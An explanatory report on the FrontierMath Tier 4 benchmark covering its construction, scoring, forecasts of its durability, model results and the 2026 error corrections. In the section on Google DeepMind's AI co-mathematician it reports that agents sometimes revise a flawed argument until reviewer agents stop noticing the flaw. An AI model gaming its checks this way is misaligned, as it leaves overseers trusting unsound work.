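# FrontierMath Tier 4: how long a research-level mathematics test was expected to resist AI, and how long it did

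## How Tier 4 was built and scored

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, used money from the AI company OpenAI to commission the problems from mathematicians, and released the set in July 2025. The best model at the time solved 3 of the 48 problems that Epoch keeps private. Some of the people involved expected the set to resist AI for two or three years. By September 2026, AI systems had collectively solved every problem in a corrected version of the set.

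Tier 4 is a benchmark, a fixed list of tasks with known answers that every model attempts under the same conditions. A company's announcement that its model has solved a difficult problem is much harder to interpret. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a paper on a later benchmark of open problems, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". Outsiders seldom learn how many other problems the model failed on, what the attempts cost, or how much a mathematician guided it.

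### Why Epoch added a fourth tier

FrontierMath began in November 2024, when leading models already scored above 90% on the usual mathematics tests. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) presented hundreds of new problems from more than 60 mathematicians and tested six models on them, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. No model solved more than 2% of the problems.

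The base set grew to 300 problems in three tiers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes them as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for an advanced graduate student. For example, the easiest sample in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* asks for the number of points on a certain curve over a finite field with 5¹⁸ elements. The model solution counts the points by brute force over three tiny fields and gets the rest from a classical theorem.

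In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had scored 25%, up from the earlier 2%. The essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that this shocked Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, though its author later thought the alarm was overdone. By April 2025 Glazer had found that o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, could solve about a fifth of the questions, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*.

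Yang-Hui He, a Tier 4 contributor, describes the tier in his lecture *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) as the organisers' response to scores of this kind. That is roughly right, though the plan is older than the o4-mini result. The base set was still unfinished when Epoch AI disclosed, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, that OpenAI had ordered an extension with harder problems.

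### Writing and filtering the problems

Professors and postdocs wrote the problems. *AI co-mathematician* (2026), a report on a research assistant for mathematicians, quotes Epoch's description of them as similar to short research projects. Each problem had to have one answer that a computer could check. Yang-Hui He, a contributor, remembers that the answer had to be a single exact number of at least 20 digits or so. Bartosz Naskręcki of Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, another contributor, told Research in Poland (2025) that the answer had to be very large so that no model could guess it by luck, and that no solution could exist online. His own solution fills 13 dense pages. Participants signed a nondisclosure agreement and communicated only through the messaging app Signal, because ordinary e-mail might end up in a model's training data.

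Epoch AI finished the set at a meeting in Berkeley, California. According to its *2025 FrontierMath Symposium*, the meeting took place on 17 and 18 May 2025 and had five judges, one each for topology, analysis, number theory, combinatorics and algebraic geometry. Thirty mathematicians attended, in groups of six. Epoch AI had asked them to bring a problem that tested mastery of a technique from their own research, and to spend the weekend working with colleagues from neighbouring fields to make it harder for AI to solve. The judges also assessed problems from the earlier months of the project, and one of their criteria for the prize was how long AI would take to solve a problem.

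Each author tested a draft problem on a current model, which at the symposium was o4-mini. If the model found the right answer, the author either discarded the problem or changed it to block the model's approach and tried again. If the model failed, the problem became a candidate for the set and the author stood to earn $7,500. Naskręcki recalls that the group discarded many proposals.

Ken Ono, the judge for number theory, lost a draft this way on the first evening. He had posed a question that specialists would recognise as open and about right for a doctoral thesis. Ono told Scientific American that o4-mini spent two minutes on the literature, then tried a simpler version of the question for practice, and reached a correct answer about ten minutes after it started. By the end of the weekend, the group had ten problems that the model could not solve.

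A filter of this kind lowers the first scores by design, even though the model and the individual problems stay the same. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all drafts are beyond a model and that it has a 50% chance of solving each of the others on any attempt. It would score 25% on all the drafts. Discarding every draft it solves in a single trial removes half of the solvable ones and lowers its expected score on the rest to 17%. Discarding every draft it solves in any of three trials lowers that score to below 6%.

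The first published results fit this pattern. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports 6.3% for o4-mini (3 of 48 problems) and zero for most other leading models. The model probably solved those three by chance, since a model that fails a problem once may solve it on another try. The gap between 6% on Tier 4 and about 20% on the base set therefore overstates how much harder the new problems were, because part of it comes from the filter. The people who wrote the problems, at least, thought the rest reflected a real difference in difficulty. Naskręcki estimated that a mathematician with a doctorate would need a month or more just to find an approach to one of them.

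### A sample problem

Two of the 50 problems are public. One is by Ono, and Yang-Hui He prints it in full. It starts from two functions of a complex number q:

F = 1 + q/(1+q)² + q⁴/((1+q)²(1+q²)²) + q⁹/((1+q)²(1+q²)²(1+q³)²) + …

G = the product of (1−qⁿ)(1−q²ⁿ⁻¹)/(1+qⁿ) over n = 1, 2, 3, …

The solver first has to find a prime ℓ, the smallest that meets four conditions:

- −ℓ is the discriminant of the ring of integers of the field generated by √−ℓ, which is true when ℓ leaves remainder 3 on division by 4.
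- The class number h of that field, a measure of how far unique factorisation fails in it, is a prime no smaller than 5.
- The powers of h run through every non-zero remainder modulo ℓ.
- The curve Y² = X³ − ℓ²X has only the four obvious rational points, counting the one at infinity.

A short program can check the first three conditions, and the first prime to pass them is 47. It fails the fourth because it leaves remainder 7 when divided by 8, and a known theorem shows that such primes give this curve infinitely many rational points. The theorem also shows that primes leaving remainder 3 give the curve only the four. The search ends at ℓ = 227, which leaves remainder 3 and has h = 5.

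Next comes a limit. As q approaches a particular 20th root of unity ζ from inside the unit circle (the 20 is 4h), what value α does F − G + F/G − G/F approach? Plugging in numbers goes badly, because F and G both explode there. Folsom, Ono and Rhoades, in *Mock Theta Functions and Quantum Modular Forms*, show the trouble in a simpler case. At q = −0.998, close to the root of unity −1, F is about −6.41 × 10⁹⁰, yet F + G is a tame 3.992. The function F is one that Srinivasa Ramanujan described in 1920, in a last letter to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, and the three authors prove an exact formula for what remains once the explosions cancel. For a 20th root of unity it reads:

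F − G → −4 × [ζ + (1+ζ)²ζ² + (1+ζ)²(1+ζ²)²ζ³ + …], with ten terms in the bracket.

In Ono's expression, F and G grow without bound while their difference stays finite, so the two fractions, F/G and G/F, both tend to 1 and cancel.

The remaining steps are routine computer algebra. Let P be the minimal polynomial of α, the simplest polynomial with rational coefficients that has α as a root. Its degree is at most 8. The solver adds P(227) and P(5), raises the sum to the fourth power and divides by the degree of the field that the roots of P generate. The result is an integer of about seventy digits.

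Nobody could guess such a number, and most mathematicians could not parse the question. But the difficulty lies mainly in recognising F and G and knowing, or finding, the theorem about their difference. Ono is a co-author of that theorem, so the problem fits Epoch's brief exactly. A solver need not prove the theorem again. It might even avoid using the theorem, undetected by the grader, by computing F − G to very high precision at a series of points, extrapolating to the limit and fitting a polynomial to the result.

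### Scoring

A model submits its answer as a Python function called answer(), which takes no input and must return the result within 30 seconds. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a correct result earns 1 point, and a wrong or missing one earns 0. The model is prompted to explain its reasoning before it submits, but the explanation does not affect the score.

Checking only final answers makes a test of this size practical. First Proof, a project in which experts read and judge complete proofs, works in batches of ten problems because the reading takes so long. But a correct answer may rest on a gap in the reasoning, a lucky pattern or an unproved guess. This method also restricts the test to questions with a definite answer, and *AI co-mathematician* points out that much of research consists of other things, such as deciding which hypotheses to drop.

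Epoch also fixes the scaffold, the software around the model. The model can run Python code as often as it likes, with 30 seconds for each run and a set list of mathematical libraries. It has a hard limit of 1,000,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and must submit an answer at 660,000. On 13 November 2025 Epoch multiplied the token limit by ten because models were increasingly running out, but it reran only some of the recent strong models. Epoch also tested a few models by hand in their web apps, where they could search the web. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* justifies this on the grounds that the problems are not public and looking up papers is legitimate. OpenAI's FrontierMath figures, such as the 25% for o3, come from a different scaffold and are not strictly comparable with Epoch's.

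With 48 private problems, one problem is worth about 2 percentage points. Epoch prints a standard error beside each score, and for a model that solves a share p of n problems the usual formula is

standard error = √(p(1−p)/n).

Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 9 of the 48 problems, so p is 0.1875 and the standard error, √(p(1−p)/48), is 0.056. Epoch therefore lists the score as 19%, plus or minus 6 points. This makes it hard to rank two models that differ by two or three problems. Results also vary between runs of the same model. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but only four of them were the same.

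For a model that solves nothing, the formula gives an error of zero. That can't be right, since a model able to solve 6% of such problems would still solve none of the 48 about one time in twenty. The formula also doesn't cover technical failures. Gemini 3 Pro never completed an attempt at three of the problems because the connection to Google's servers kept failing, and Epoch AI counted all three as wrong. If the model had solved them, its score would have risen to 25%, an increase as large as the stated error.

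### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owns the 300 problems of the base set. Many contributors did not know this when they wrote their problems. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor and received that permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch later conceded that it should have been more open with contributors. The website for the Tier 4 symposium named OpenAI as the funder.

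OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, and Epoch holds out the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI also has all 290 private problems in the base set and the solutions to 237 of them. OpenAI has agreed not to train its models on the material, but only verbally.

If an OpenAI model had learned the answers to the 28 problems, it should do better on those than on the 20 held-out ones. So far, OpenAI's models have done worse on the 28. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20, and GPT-5.4 Pro later showed a similar gap. This is decent evidence against large-scale leakage, but it is not conclusive, because the 20 may simply be easier, which could hide a modest benefit from access to the other 28. A sharper test would compare the gap for OpenAI's models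 with the gap for models from companies that never had access. Leakage of the 28 doesn't affect the score on the 20, but with so few questions each one counts for 5 percentage points.

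## How long people expected it to last

People who predicted how long Tier 4 would last made three kinds of claim. Some said AI would leave at least one problem unsolved for a long time. Others estimated how high the single-run score (the share of problems a system gets right when it submits one answer to each) would be on a given date. Still others gave a date for saturation, the point at which scores are so near the maximum that the test no longer separates the best systems.

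One of these claims can come true while another fails. A model that solves 44 of the 48 private problems scores 92%, which most people would call saturation, but the other four might stay unsolved for decades. Conversely, if ten models each solved a different tenth of the problems, every problem would be solved, but no model would score more than about 10%. Saturation is also vague without a threshold, and people have used the word to mean anything from solving just over half of the problems to solving 90%.

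### What the mathematicians expected

*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that Epoch once wrote on its public page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades. This had some basis at the time, because the models in all of Epoch's tests had together solved only three problems, and even those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified.

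Epoch claimed only that some of the problems might take decades, so a single one still unsolved in the 2040s would support the claim, even if scores were high by then. Strictly, no result could refute it, because saying that a problem might take decades doesn't rule out its being solved in a year. But it would have been odd for Epoch to write this unless it thought the chance was substantial.

Epoch AI also asked the judges of the Berkeley symposium prize to weigh how long each problem would resist AI, alongside its originality and depth of solution. They could do this by comparing problems, without estimating a date, and the winner may not have been the problem they expected to last longest.

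Wolf, writing in July 2025, quotes Igor Pak, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, as saying that some problems "will be solved within 5, 10 years" and that others "might not be able to solve for the next 50 years". Wolf credits the material to Epoch but does not say which tier Pak had in mind, and the second quotation is missing its subject. If Pak meant Tier 4, the missing subject must be AI, because the problems' authors had already solved them all. On that reading, Pak expected AI to solve the easier problems by 2035 and thought it might be unable to solve the hardest before 2075.

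Wolf's article also quotes a prediction about Tier 3, which was the hardest tier when the prediction was made in 2024. Terence Tao, who holds a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had looked at some of the research-level problems in the original FrontierMath and predicted that they would "resist AIs for several years". Wolf does attribute the remark to Tier 3, but it appears only a paragraph after the first Tier 4 scores, so a hasty reader could easily think Tao meant Tier 4.

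Naskręcki, the contributor from Poznań, made the clearest forecast for Tier 4 itself. On 11 September 2025 he told Research in Poland that AI would saturate the benchmark in "two to three years", or between September 2027 and September 2028. He defined saturation as AI giving "correct answers to most of the problems". Taken literally, that would require solving 25 of the 48 private problems, a score of 52%, whereas professional forecasters tend to use a threshold of 80% or 90%. The forecast still implied fast progress, since AI had solved four of the 50 problems by then. Naskręcki thought that a model able to solve most of them would deserve to be called a truly good mathematician.

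Naskręcki thought AI was brilliant at combining existing knowledge but unable to create new concepts. A Tier 4 problem has a known solution, which its author built largely from techniques in their own field, so an AI that is very good at combining existing knowledge should eventually solve it. Naskręcki expected that mathematicians would then be left to come up with "new, crazy mathematical ideas".

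### Bets on the score

The mathematicians judged Tier 4 by its problems, while forecasters on prediction sites paid more attention to AI models' scores and made predictions months ahead rather than decades.

Manifold is a website where users bet play money on future events, and the price of an outcome is a rough estimate of its probability. Its market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* opened on the day of the release, when the top score was 6%. Traders bet on the best single-run score by the end of 2025. On 30 October, with the record at 13% according to Epoch AI, they gave a 50% chance to a final score between 10% and 20%, and a 28% chance to one between 20% and 30%. By 13 December those chances were 61% and 22%.

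These traders expected slow but steady gains. One, who admitted to not having researched the questions much, thought AI needed a new method for transferring skills between domains. The prices are only a rough guide, though. Just 16 people had traded by mid-December, and all five bands above 50% stood at exactly 1.9%, probably because traders had neglected them rather than considered each one. The two favourite bands were also only one problem apart, since nine correct answers fall in the lower band and ten in the upper.

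The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the website AI Digest ran a larger survey about AI progress in 2026, including the year's best Tier 4 score. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* set a deadline of 25 January. The previous year's survey drew 421 people, whom Epoch AI describes as mostly junior. Nearly three quarters had some experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

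That group's earlier forecast for mathematics had been accurate. The 2025 survey, which collected answers both before and after the o3 announcement, included a question on the original FrontierMath tiers. The median forecast for the end of the year was 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

The respondents were less accurate on other tests. They forecast 62% on a set of cybersecurity tasks, and the result was 82%. Epoch suspects that many of them judged by how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the existing trend. On a set of programming tasks they forecast 88%, and the result was 80.9%. Some respondents had argued that scores usually rise quickly once they are no longer near zero. Both kinds of reasoning matter for Tier 4, because it was meant to look very hard and its scores were just beginning to rise.

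In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who had come third in the 2025 survey, predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Epoch Capabilities Index would reach 169 by the end of the year. The index combines 37 benchmarks into a single scale, so any value on it implies a score on each of them. The best model stood at 154, and the top value had been growing by 15.5 points a year. Cotra's forecast relied entirely on that trend continuing at the same pace for another year.

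Cotra's median forecast for Tier 4 was whatever score corresponded to an index of 169, with no separate number given. For Tiers 1-3 that score was about 85%, which Cotra lowered to roughly 80%, reasoning that progress would probably slow near the top of the scale. Cotra made no such adjustment for Tier 4, where scores were still far from the top. About a month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra already considered the January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

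Manifold users could bet on the survey's Tier 4 question in the market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*. The rules allowed any tools and scaffolds but excluded systems that submit several answers and keep the one the grader accepts, since mathematicians have to commit to one answer.

The system also could not cost more than paying people to do the same work. To set this limit, the rules rank the problems by what a human solution would cost. An AI that solves half of them may spend the combined cost of the cheaper half, plus, for each problem it fails, the cost of the most expensive problem in that half. This limit was probably generous, since it comes to thousands of dollars per problem if Naskręcki's estimate of a month or more for each is right.

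The prices on Manifold in February and those in May were as follows:

| Best Tier 4 score by the end of 2026 | Price on 23 February | Price on 9 May |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 1% | 1% |
| 30–40% | 4% | 3% |
| 40–50% | 11% | 8% |
| 50–60% | 23% | 15% |
| 60–70% | 26% | 30% |
| 70–80% | 22% | 27% |
| 80–90% | 9% | 12% |
| 90% or more | 4% | 4% |

The chance of a score of 80% or more therefore rose from 13% to 16%. Assuming an even spread within each band, the median forecast rose from about 64% to about 68%. The traders thought the best system would probably solve well over half of the problems by December, but they did not expect saturation by any of the stricter definitions. The price of a score of 90% or more did not change.

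The shift was small even though GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 38%, which came between the two dates, looked like big news. One trader called the new results "insane" but found that another had already priced them in. The second trader replied that they had probably overreacted. By May, 33 people had traded, about twice as many as in the 2025 market but still a small group.

The rules also required the bets to be settled on an updated version of Tier 4 if Epoch AI released one of comparable difficulty. Two days after the May prices, Epoch AI announced that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* replaced the original set on 12 June. The traders who put 16% on a score of at least 80% had therefore unknowingly bet on a version that had not yet been released.

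Four days after the replacement, traders in another market, Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, put the chance of reaching 80% at 98.9%. That market used the top score on Epoch's leaderboard and had no cost limit, so the two markets' probabilities are not quite comparable. Because that probability was so close to 100%, traders were probably reading the new leaderboard more than forecasting.

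Metaculus, a site that collects probability estimates without betting, had a similar question, *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*. The question drew 143 forecasters and covered four benchmarks, including Tier 4, with a deadline of September 2026. Metaculus settled the parts on the other three benchmarks and annulled the one on Tier 4, presumably because the problems had changed.

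### What the 23% in the LEAP survey counts

The largest group of experts to forecast FrontierMath scores was the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in June 2025. Its 339 members are computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 23% of the experts expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030, compared with 6% of a sample of the general public.

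The panel forecast the best score on Tiers 1-3, not Tier 4, at the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. Murphy and colleagues wrote the question before Epoch released Tier 4. They told the panellists that Epoch was adding problems that would take experts weeks or months, and that the question excluded those problems. The panellists saw o4-mini's score of 19% as a starting point.

The 23% is a share of experts, not a probability. Each expert gave a median forecast, the score they thought the best model was as likely to exceed as to miss. Murphy and colleagues defined saturation as 90% and counted the experts whose median was higher, plus half of those who answered exactly 90%.

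A count like this can differ greatly from the probability the experts gave. The count would have been zero if every panellist had put the probability of a score above 90% at 40%, and 100% if they had all put it at 60%. The medians are more informative. The median expert expected a score of 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%.

Experts who thought that Tiers 1-3 would probably stay below 90% until 2031 would presumably have said the same of Tier 4, which is harder. If so, these figures suggest that at most about 23% of experts expected a score of 90% on Tier 4 by then. Murphy and colleagues included Tier 4 in a later question, but only as part of an average over several benchmarks, so no forecast for Tier 4 alone can be extracted from it.

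LEAP and Manifold also took opposite approaches to a change in the problems. If Epoch altered Tiers 1-3, Murphy and colleagues planned to have someone test the models on the original version from April 2025. But that version contains the errors that Epoch's review later flagged, and a model gets no credit for a correct answer if the official one is wrong. If the review correctly flagged errors in roughly a third of the problems, a model is unlikely to reach 90% on the original version by answering correctly.

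## Scores on the original problems, July 2025 to May 2026

The record on version 1 of Tier 4, the set as Epoch first released it, rose from 3 of the 48 private problems in July 2025 to 23 in May 2026. The table shows the record over time and the total number of problems that any system had solved by each date. Two of those totals are ranges because they fall between known counts.

| Date | System | Solved, of 48 | Ever solved by any system | How the run worked |
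|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini (OpenAI) | 3 (6%) | 3 | Epoch's scaffold, 100,000 tokens |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google) | 5 (10%) | 8 | By hand in the Gemini app, with web search |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 6 (13%) | 9 | Once by hand in the web app, with web search, and once on Epoch's scaffold |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 9 (19%) | 9–13 | Epoch's scaffold, 1,000,000 tokens |
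| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 15 (31%) | 17 | By hand on the ChatGPT website |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 18 (38%) | 20 | By Epoch, before the model's release |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 19 (40%) | 20–22 | Score published by OpenAI |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician (Google DeepMind) | 23 (48%) | 25 | By Epoch in the system's own interface, up to 48 hours per problem, no token limit |

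In April, GPT-5.5 Pro beat GPT-5.4 Pro's record by one problem, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). The standard model improved more, from 13 problems solved with GPT-5.4 to 17 with GPT-5.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 11.

### Differences between the runs

The tenfold increase in the token limit in November 2025 probably added little to the scores. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 25% on Tiers 1-3 with the smaller limit and 29% with the larger one. But GPT-5 exceeded the smaller limit on only 3% of the problems, so part of that gain was probably luck.

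The effect of web search, which Epoch's scaffold lacks, is harder to dismiss. On Tiers 1-3, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other system had solved, which Epoch AI attributed to its search tool. On Tier 4, however, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in a run with search and six in a run without it. There is no such pair of runs for GPT-5.2 Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* gives 17% for GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, but that is a different configuration of the model, so the gap between it and GPT-5.2 Pro can't be attributed to search alone.

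Testing by hand also involved some judgment. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes how four evaluators entered all 350 FrontierMath problems into the Gemini app, retried up to ten times when it failed to respond, and accepted correct answers in the wrong format. One of Deep Think's five correct answers on Tier 4 depended on this leniency. When Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was tested in July, network errors and timeouts interrupted eight of its 48 attempts. Epoch AI scored those attempts as they stood, which usually meant a zero. Grok 4 solved one problem.

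In January 2026 Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch regraded the models' existing answers. The other had a faulty statement, and Epoch gave the corrected version only to models that had scored above 10%. GPT-5.2 Pro gained credit for both, and its total of 15 appears to include them. GPT-5 Pro gained credit for one, which should have raised its score on Epoch's scaffold from six to seven.

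These differences are far too small to explain a rise of 20 problems, but they are large enough to make a lead of one or two uncertain, such as GPT-5 Pro's over Deep Think or GPT-5.5 Pro's over GPT-5.4 Pro.

### Reliability and new ability

To distinguish better reliability from new capability, Epoch AI tracks the ever-solved share, the share of problems that any model has solved in any run, under the name "pass@the-kitchen-sink". It reads a new model's gains as better reliability if they all come from problems that earlier models had solved at least once, and counts solutions to problems no earlier model had solved as a meaningful advance in capability.

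In October 2025 the Tier 4 pool held nine problems, and GPT-5 Pro solved six of them in a single run. A model that always solved those nine and no others would have scored 19%. Three months later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31%, so reliability alone can't explain the rise. The pool had grown to 13 by then, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those plus four others. Gemini 3 Pro had solved nine, so GPT-5.2 Pro gained two problems from the existing pool and four from outside it.

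In March, by contrast, GPT-5.4 Pro solved only one problem that no model had solved before, but it also solved 17 of the 18 that earlier models had solved. After that, models could gain almost nothing by solving those problems more reliably. A model that solved every problem any model had ever solved would have scored 42%, only two problems more than GPT-5.4 Pro.

The ever-solved share can grow simply because Epoch AI runs more tests. To measure this effect, Epoch gave GPT-5 the Tier 1-3 problems 32 times. It solved 46% of them at least once, compared with 29% in a single run, but going from 16 runs to 32 added only 1.5 percentage points. Epoch then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none of them.

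A smaller experiment on Tier 4 gave a similar result. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 ten more times at its xhigh setting. Across the runs, the model solved 38% of the problems at least once, the same share that GPT-5.4 Pro solved in one run. In one of the ten runs, GPT-5.4 solved a problem that no model had solved before. Naskręcki, who wrote that problem, had predicted six months earlier that AI would take two to three years to saturate the benchmark.

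### What the problems' authors thought of the solutions

Epoch AI asked several authors to review how the models reached their answers. Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics, had two problems in the set. GPT-5 solved one and GPT-5.1 the other, and GPT-5.2 Pro later solved both. Pantone accepted the solutions as valid but told Epoch that both used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended.

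Gemini 2.5 Deep Think took a similar shortcut on a variant of a public sample problem from the easier tiers. The intended solution uses a known formula, which the solver must find in the literature or derive. In some attempts, Deep Think instead calculated small cases and guessed the formula from the pattern. Epoch AI notes that FrontierMath problems are supposed to resist such guessing, but that models can be very good at it.

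Other authors had fewer reservations. Jonathan Novak, whose problem concerned a limit from random matrix theory, said that Deep Think's approach was "identical to what I had in mind". He added that essentially the same argument works for a large class of such limits, which suggests that the problem was closer to routine for a specialist than its place in Tier 4 implies. Ono, the Berkeley judge, was generally favourable about the solution to one of his problems but found its explanation somewhat lacking in rigour. After a correct answer to his problem, the topologist Joel Hass proposed a harder version, which GPT-5.2 Pro also solved. The second solution is better evidence of understanding than the first, because a lucky shortcut would be less likely to work on both versions.

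When GPT-5.4 Pro solved the new problem in March, it apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work, according to a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Finding an obscure paper and seeing how to use it is a research skill, but the author designed the problem to test something else.

Another FrontierMath contributor believed that a formula in his problem appeared nowhere in the literature, until an AI model found it in slides he had written and forgotten. Epoch AI argues that knowledge can partly replace creativity, because someone who knows more of the existing work has less to invent. It attributed Deep Think's progress mainly to wider knowledge and more accurate calculation, which fits Naskręcki's view of what AI does well.

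Shortcuts could also lead models to wrong answers. One contributor whose problem was still unsolved in January thought that models failed because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. He had faced the same question in his own research, where he had to prove the point and found that the truth was subtler.

### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI's models set five of the eight records in the table, and the company's access to 28 of the problems could have given them an advantage. But GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of those 28 problems and 50% of the 20 held-out problems, while GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%.

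These gaps are wide for such small groups. If GPT-5.2 Pro's 15 correct answers had fallen at random among the 48 problems, ten or more would have landed in the held-out group only about 2% of the time. For GPT-5.4 Pro, the chance is between 3% and 4%. Epoch did not consider that model's gap statistically significant, which is reasonable because a standard test also counts equally large gaps in the other direction. The two results are also far from independent, because the models solved mostly the same problems. The simplest explanation is that the held-out problems happen to be easier.

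On Tiers 1-3, by contrast, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. It solved 52% of those and 42% of the 53 whose solutions Epoch held back. Leaked solutions would produce a gap in this direction, but with so few held-back problems, the ten-point difference is about 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance.

These comparisons can't show how many of the same problems a system could solve if its developer had never seen them. Google DeepMind's result in May was better evidence of that.

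### The AI co-mathematician

The last record on version 1 belongs to a team of AI agents that Google DeepMind built to help mathematicians with open-ended research. The agents run on standard Gemini models with no special training. According to *AI co-mathematician*, the user talks to a project coordinator, an agent that helps define the question and divides the work into goals. It then opens one or more workstreams for each goal, and these can run in parallel. Each workstream has its own coordinator, which can search the literature, assign programming to a coding agent or request a proof from Gemini Deep Think. The agents exchange messages and keep their work in shared files.

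Much of the design is meant to stop agents from declaring success too early. A coding agent can't mark a program as finished until its tests pass and a reviewer agent accepts it. Each workstream must also produce a written report, and several reviewer agents check the report's logic, references and computer output. The workstream is complete only when all of them approve. If the workstream's coordinator can't satisfy them, it reports the problem to the project coordinator, and the system warns the user that the work is unfinished.

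These reviews sometimes fail. An agent that can't repair a flawed argument may keep revising it until the reviewers no longer notice the flaw. Agents can also get stuck in what the developers call a "death spiral", an endless cycle of revision and rejection in which the reasoning grows steadily less grounded.

For Tier 4, the developers removed the human from the process. The system skipped the opening conversation, worked towards the single goal of solving the problem, and had to give one final answer within 48 hours. Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the agents' work.

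The system solved 23 problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind many of its agents, had solved nine on its own (OpenAI's table has eight). The developers credit the parallel workstreams, the reviews and the tools. A test on another set of research problems gives some idea of how these help. The system translated the core of a question about geometric tilings into a large logic puzzle and gave it to a standard solver, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think each attempted a much harder theoretical solution. In a combinatorics problem, the reviewers caught several logical errors similar to those the other models had made.

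Still, the system used far more computing than a single model, and the Tier 4 result doesn't show how much of the gain came from that and how much from the system's design. Extra attempts alone would probably not have produced the gain. Ten runs of GPT-5.4 together solved 18 problems, counting any problem that at least one run got right, compared with 13 for the single run in OpenAI's table. The co-mathematician solved 14 more problems than its base model while submitting only one answer to each.

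Three of the 23 problems it solved had not been solved by any system Epoch had tested before. It missed only two that others had solved, so the number of problems solved by at least one system rose from 22 to 25. Most of its improvement over Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore came from problems that some other system had already solved.

Google had no access to the private problems, yet its system solved all but two of those that any earlier system had solved. It therefore missed at most two of the problems that OpenAI's earlier models had solved. Access might have helped OpenAI solve some of the others sooner, but it wasn't necessary for solving them.

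That left 23 problems no system had solved. Some may have been impossible to get right, since in June Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed another seven.

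## The corrections of June 2026 and the last unsolved problem

As many as 19 of the 23 private problems that no AI had solved by May 2026 may have gone unsolved because the question or its official answer was wrong.

### How the errors came to light

OpenAI noticed the trouble first, according to 量子位: while testing its models, the company found more errors in FrontierMath than it had expected. Epoch then began its own audit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 screened the problems for signs of a mistake, and mathematicians reviewed the results problem by problem. When Epoch AI announced on 11 May that the review had flagged about a third of all FrontierMath problems, it already believed that most of the flags were valid. The final count, published with version 2 on 12 June, was higher still:

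| | Tiers 1-3 | Tier 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Tier 4 had a slightly lower error rate than the base set, but a much larger share of its faulty problems were removed instead of repaired, probably because research-level problems are harder to repair. If the author's argument has a gap, someone may have to redo weeks of work to find the right answer.

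Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". For example, the statement of PLD1, a public sample problem from the base set, contained a mistake. Several models answered 281718171540, which was correct for the question as written but did not match the official answer. Epoch AI corrected the statement in January 2026. Other faults included ambiguous questions, wrong official answers and bugs in the programs that checked the answers.

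The audit found errors in 43% of the problems, far more than Epoch AI had expected. When Epoch released the base set, it estimated that 7% of the problems had such errors. In October 2025 it used 10% as a cautious figure and knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%.

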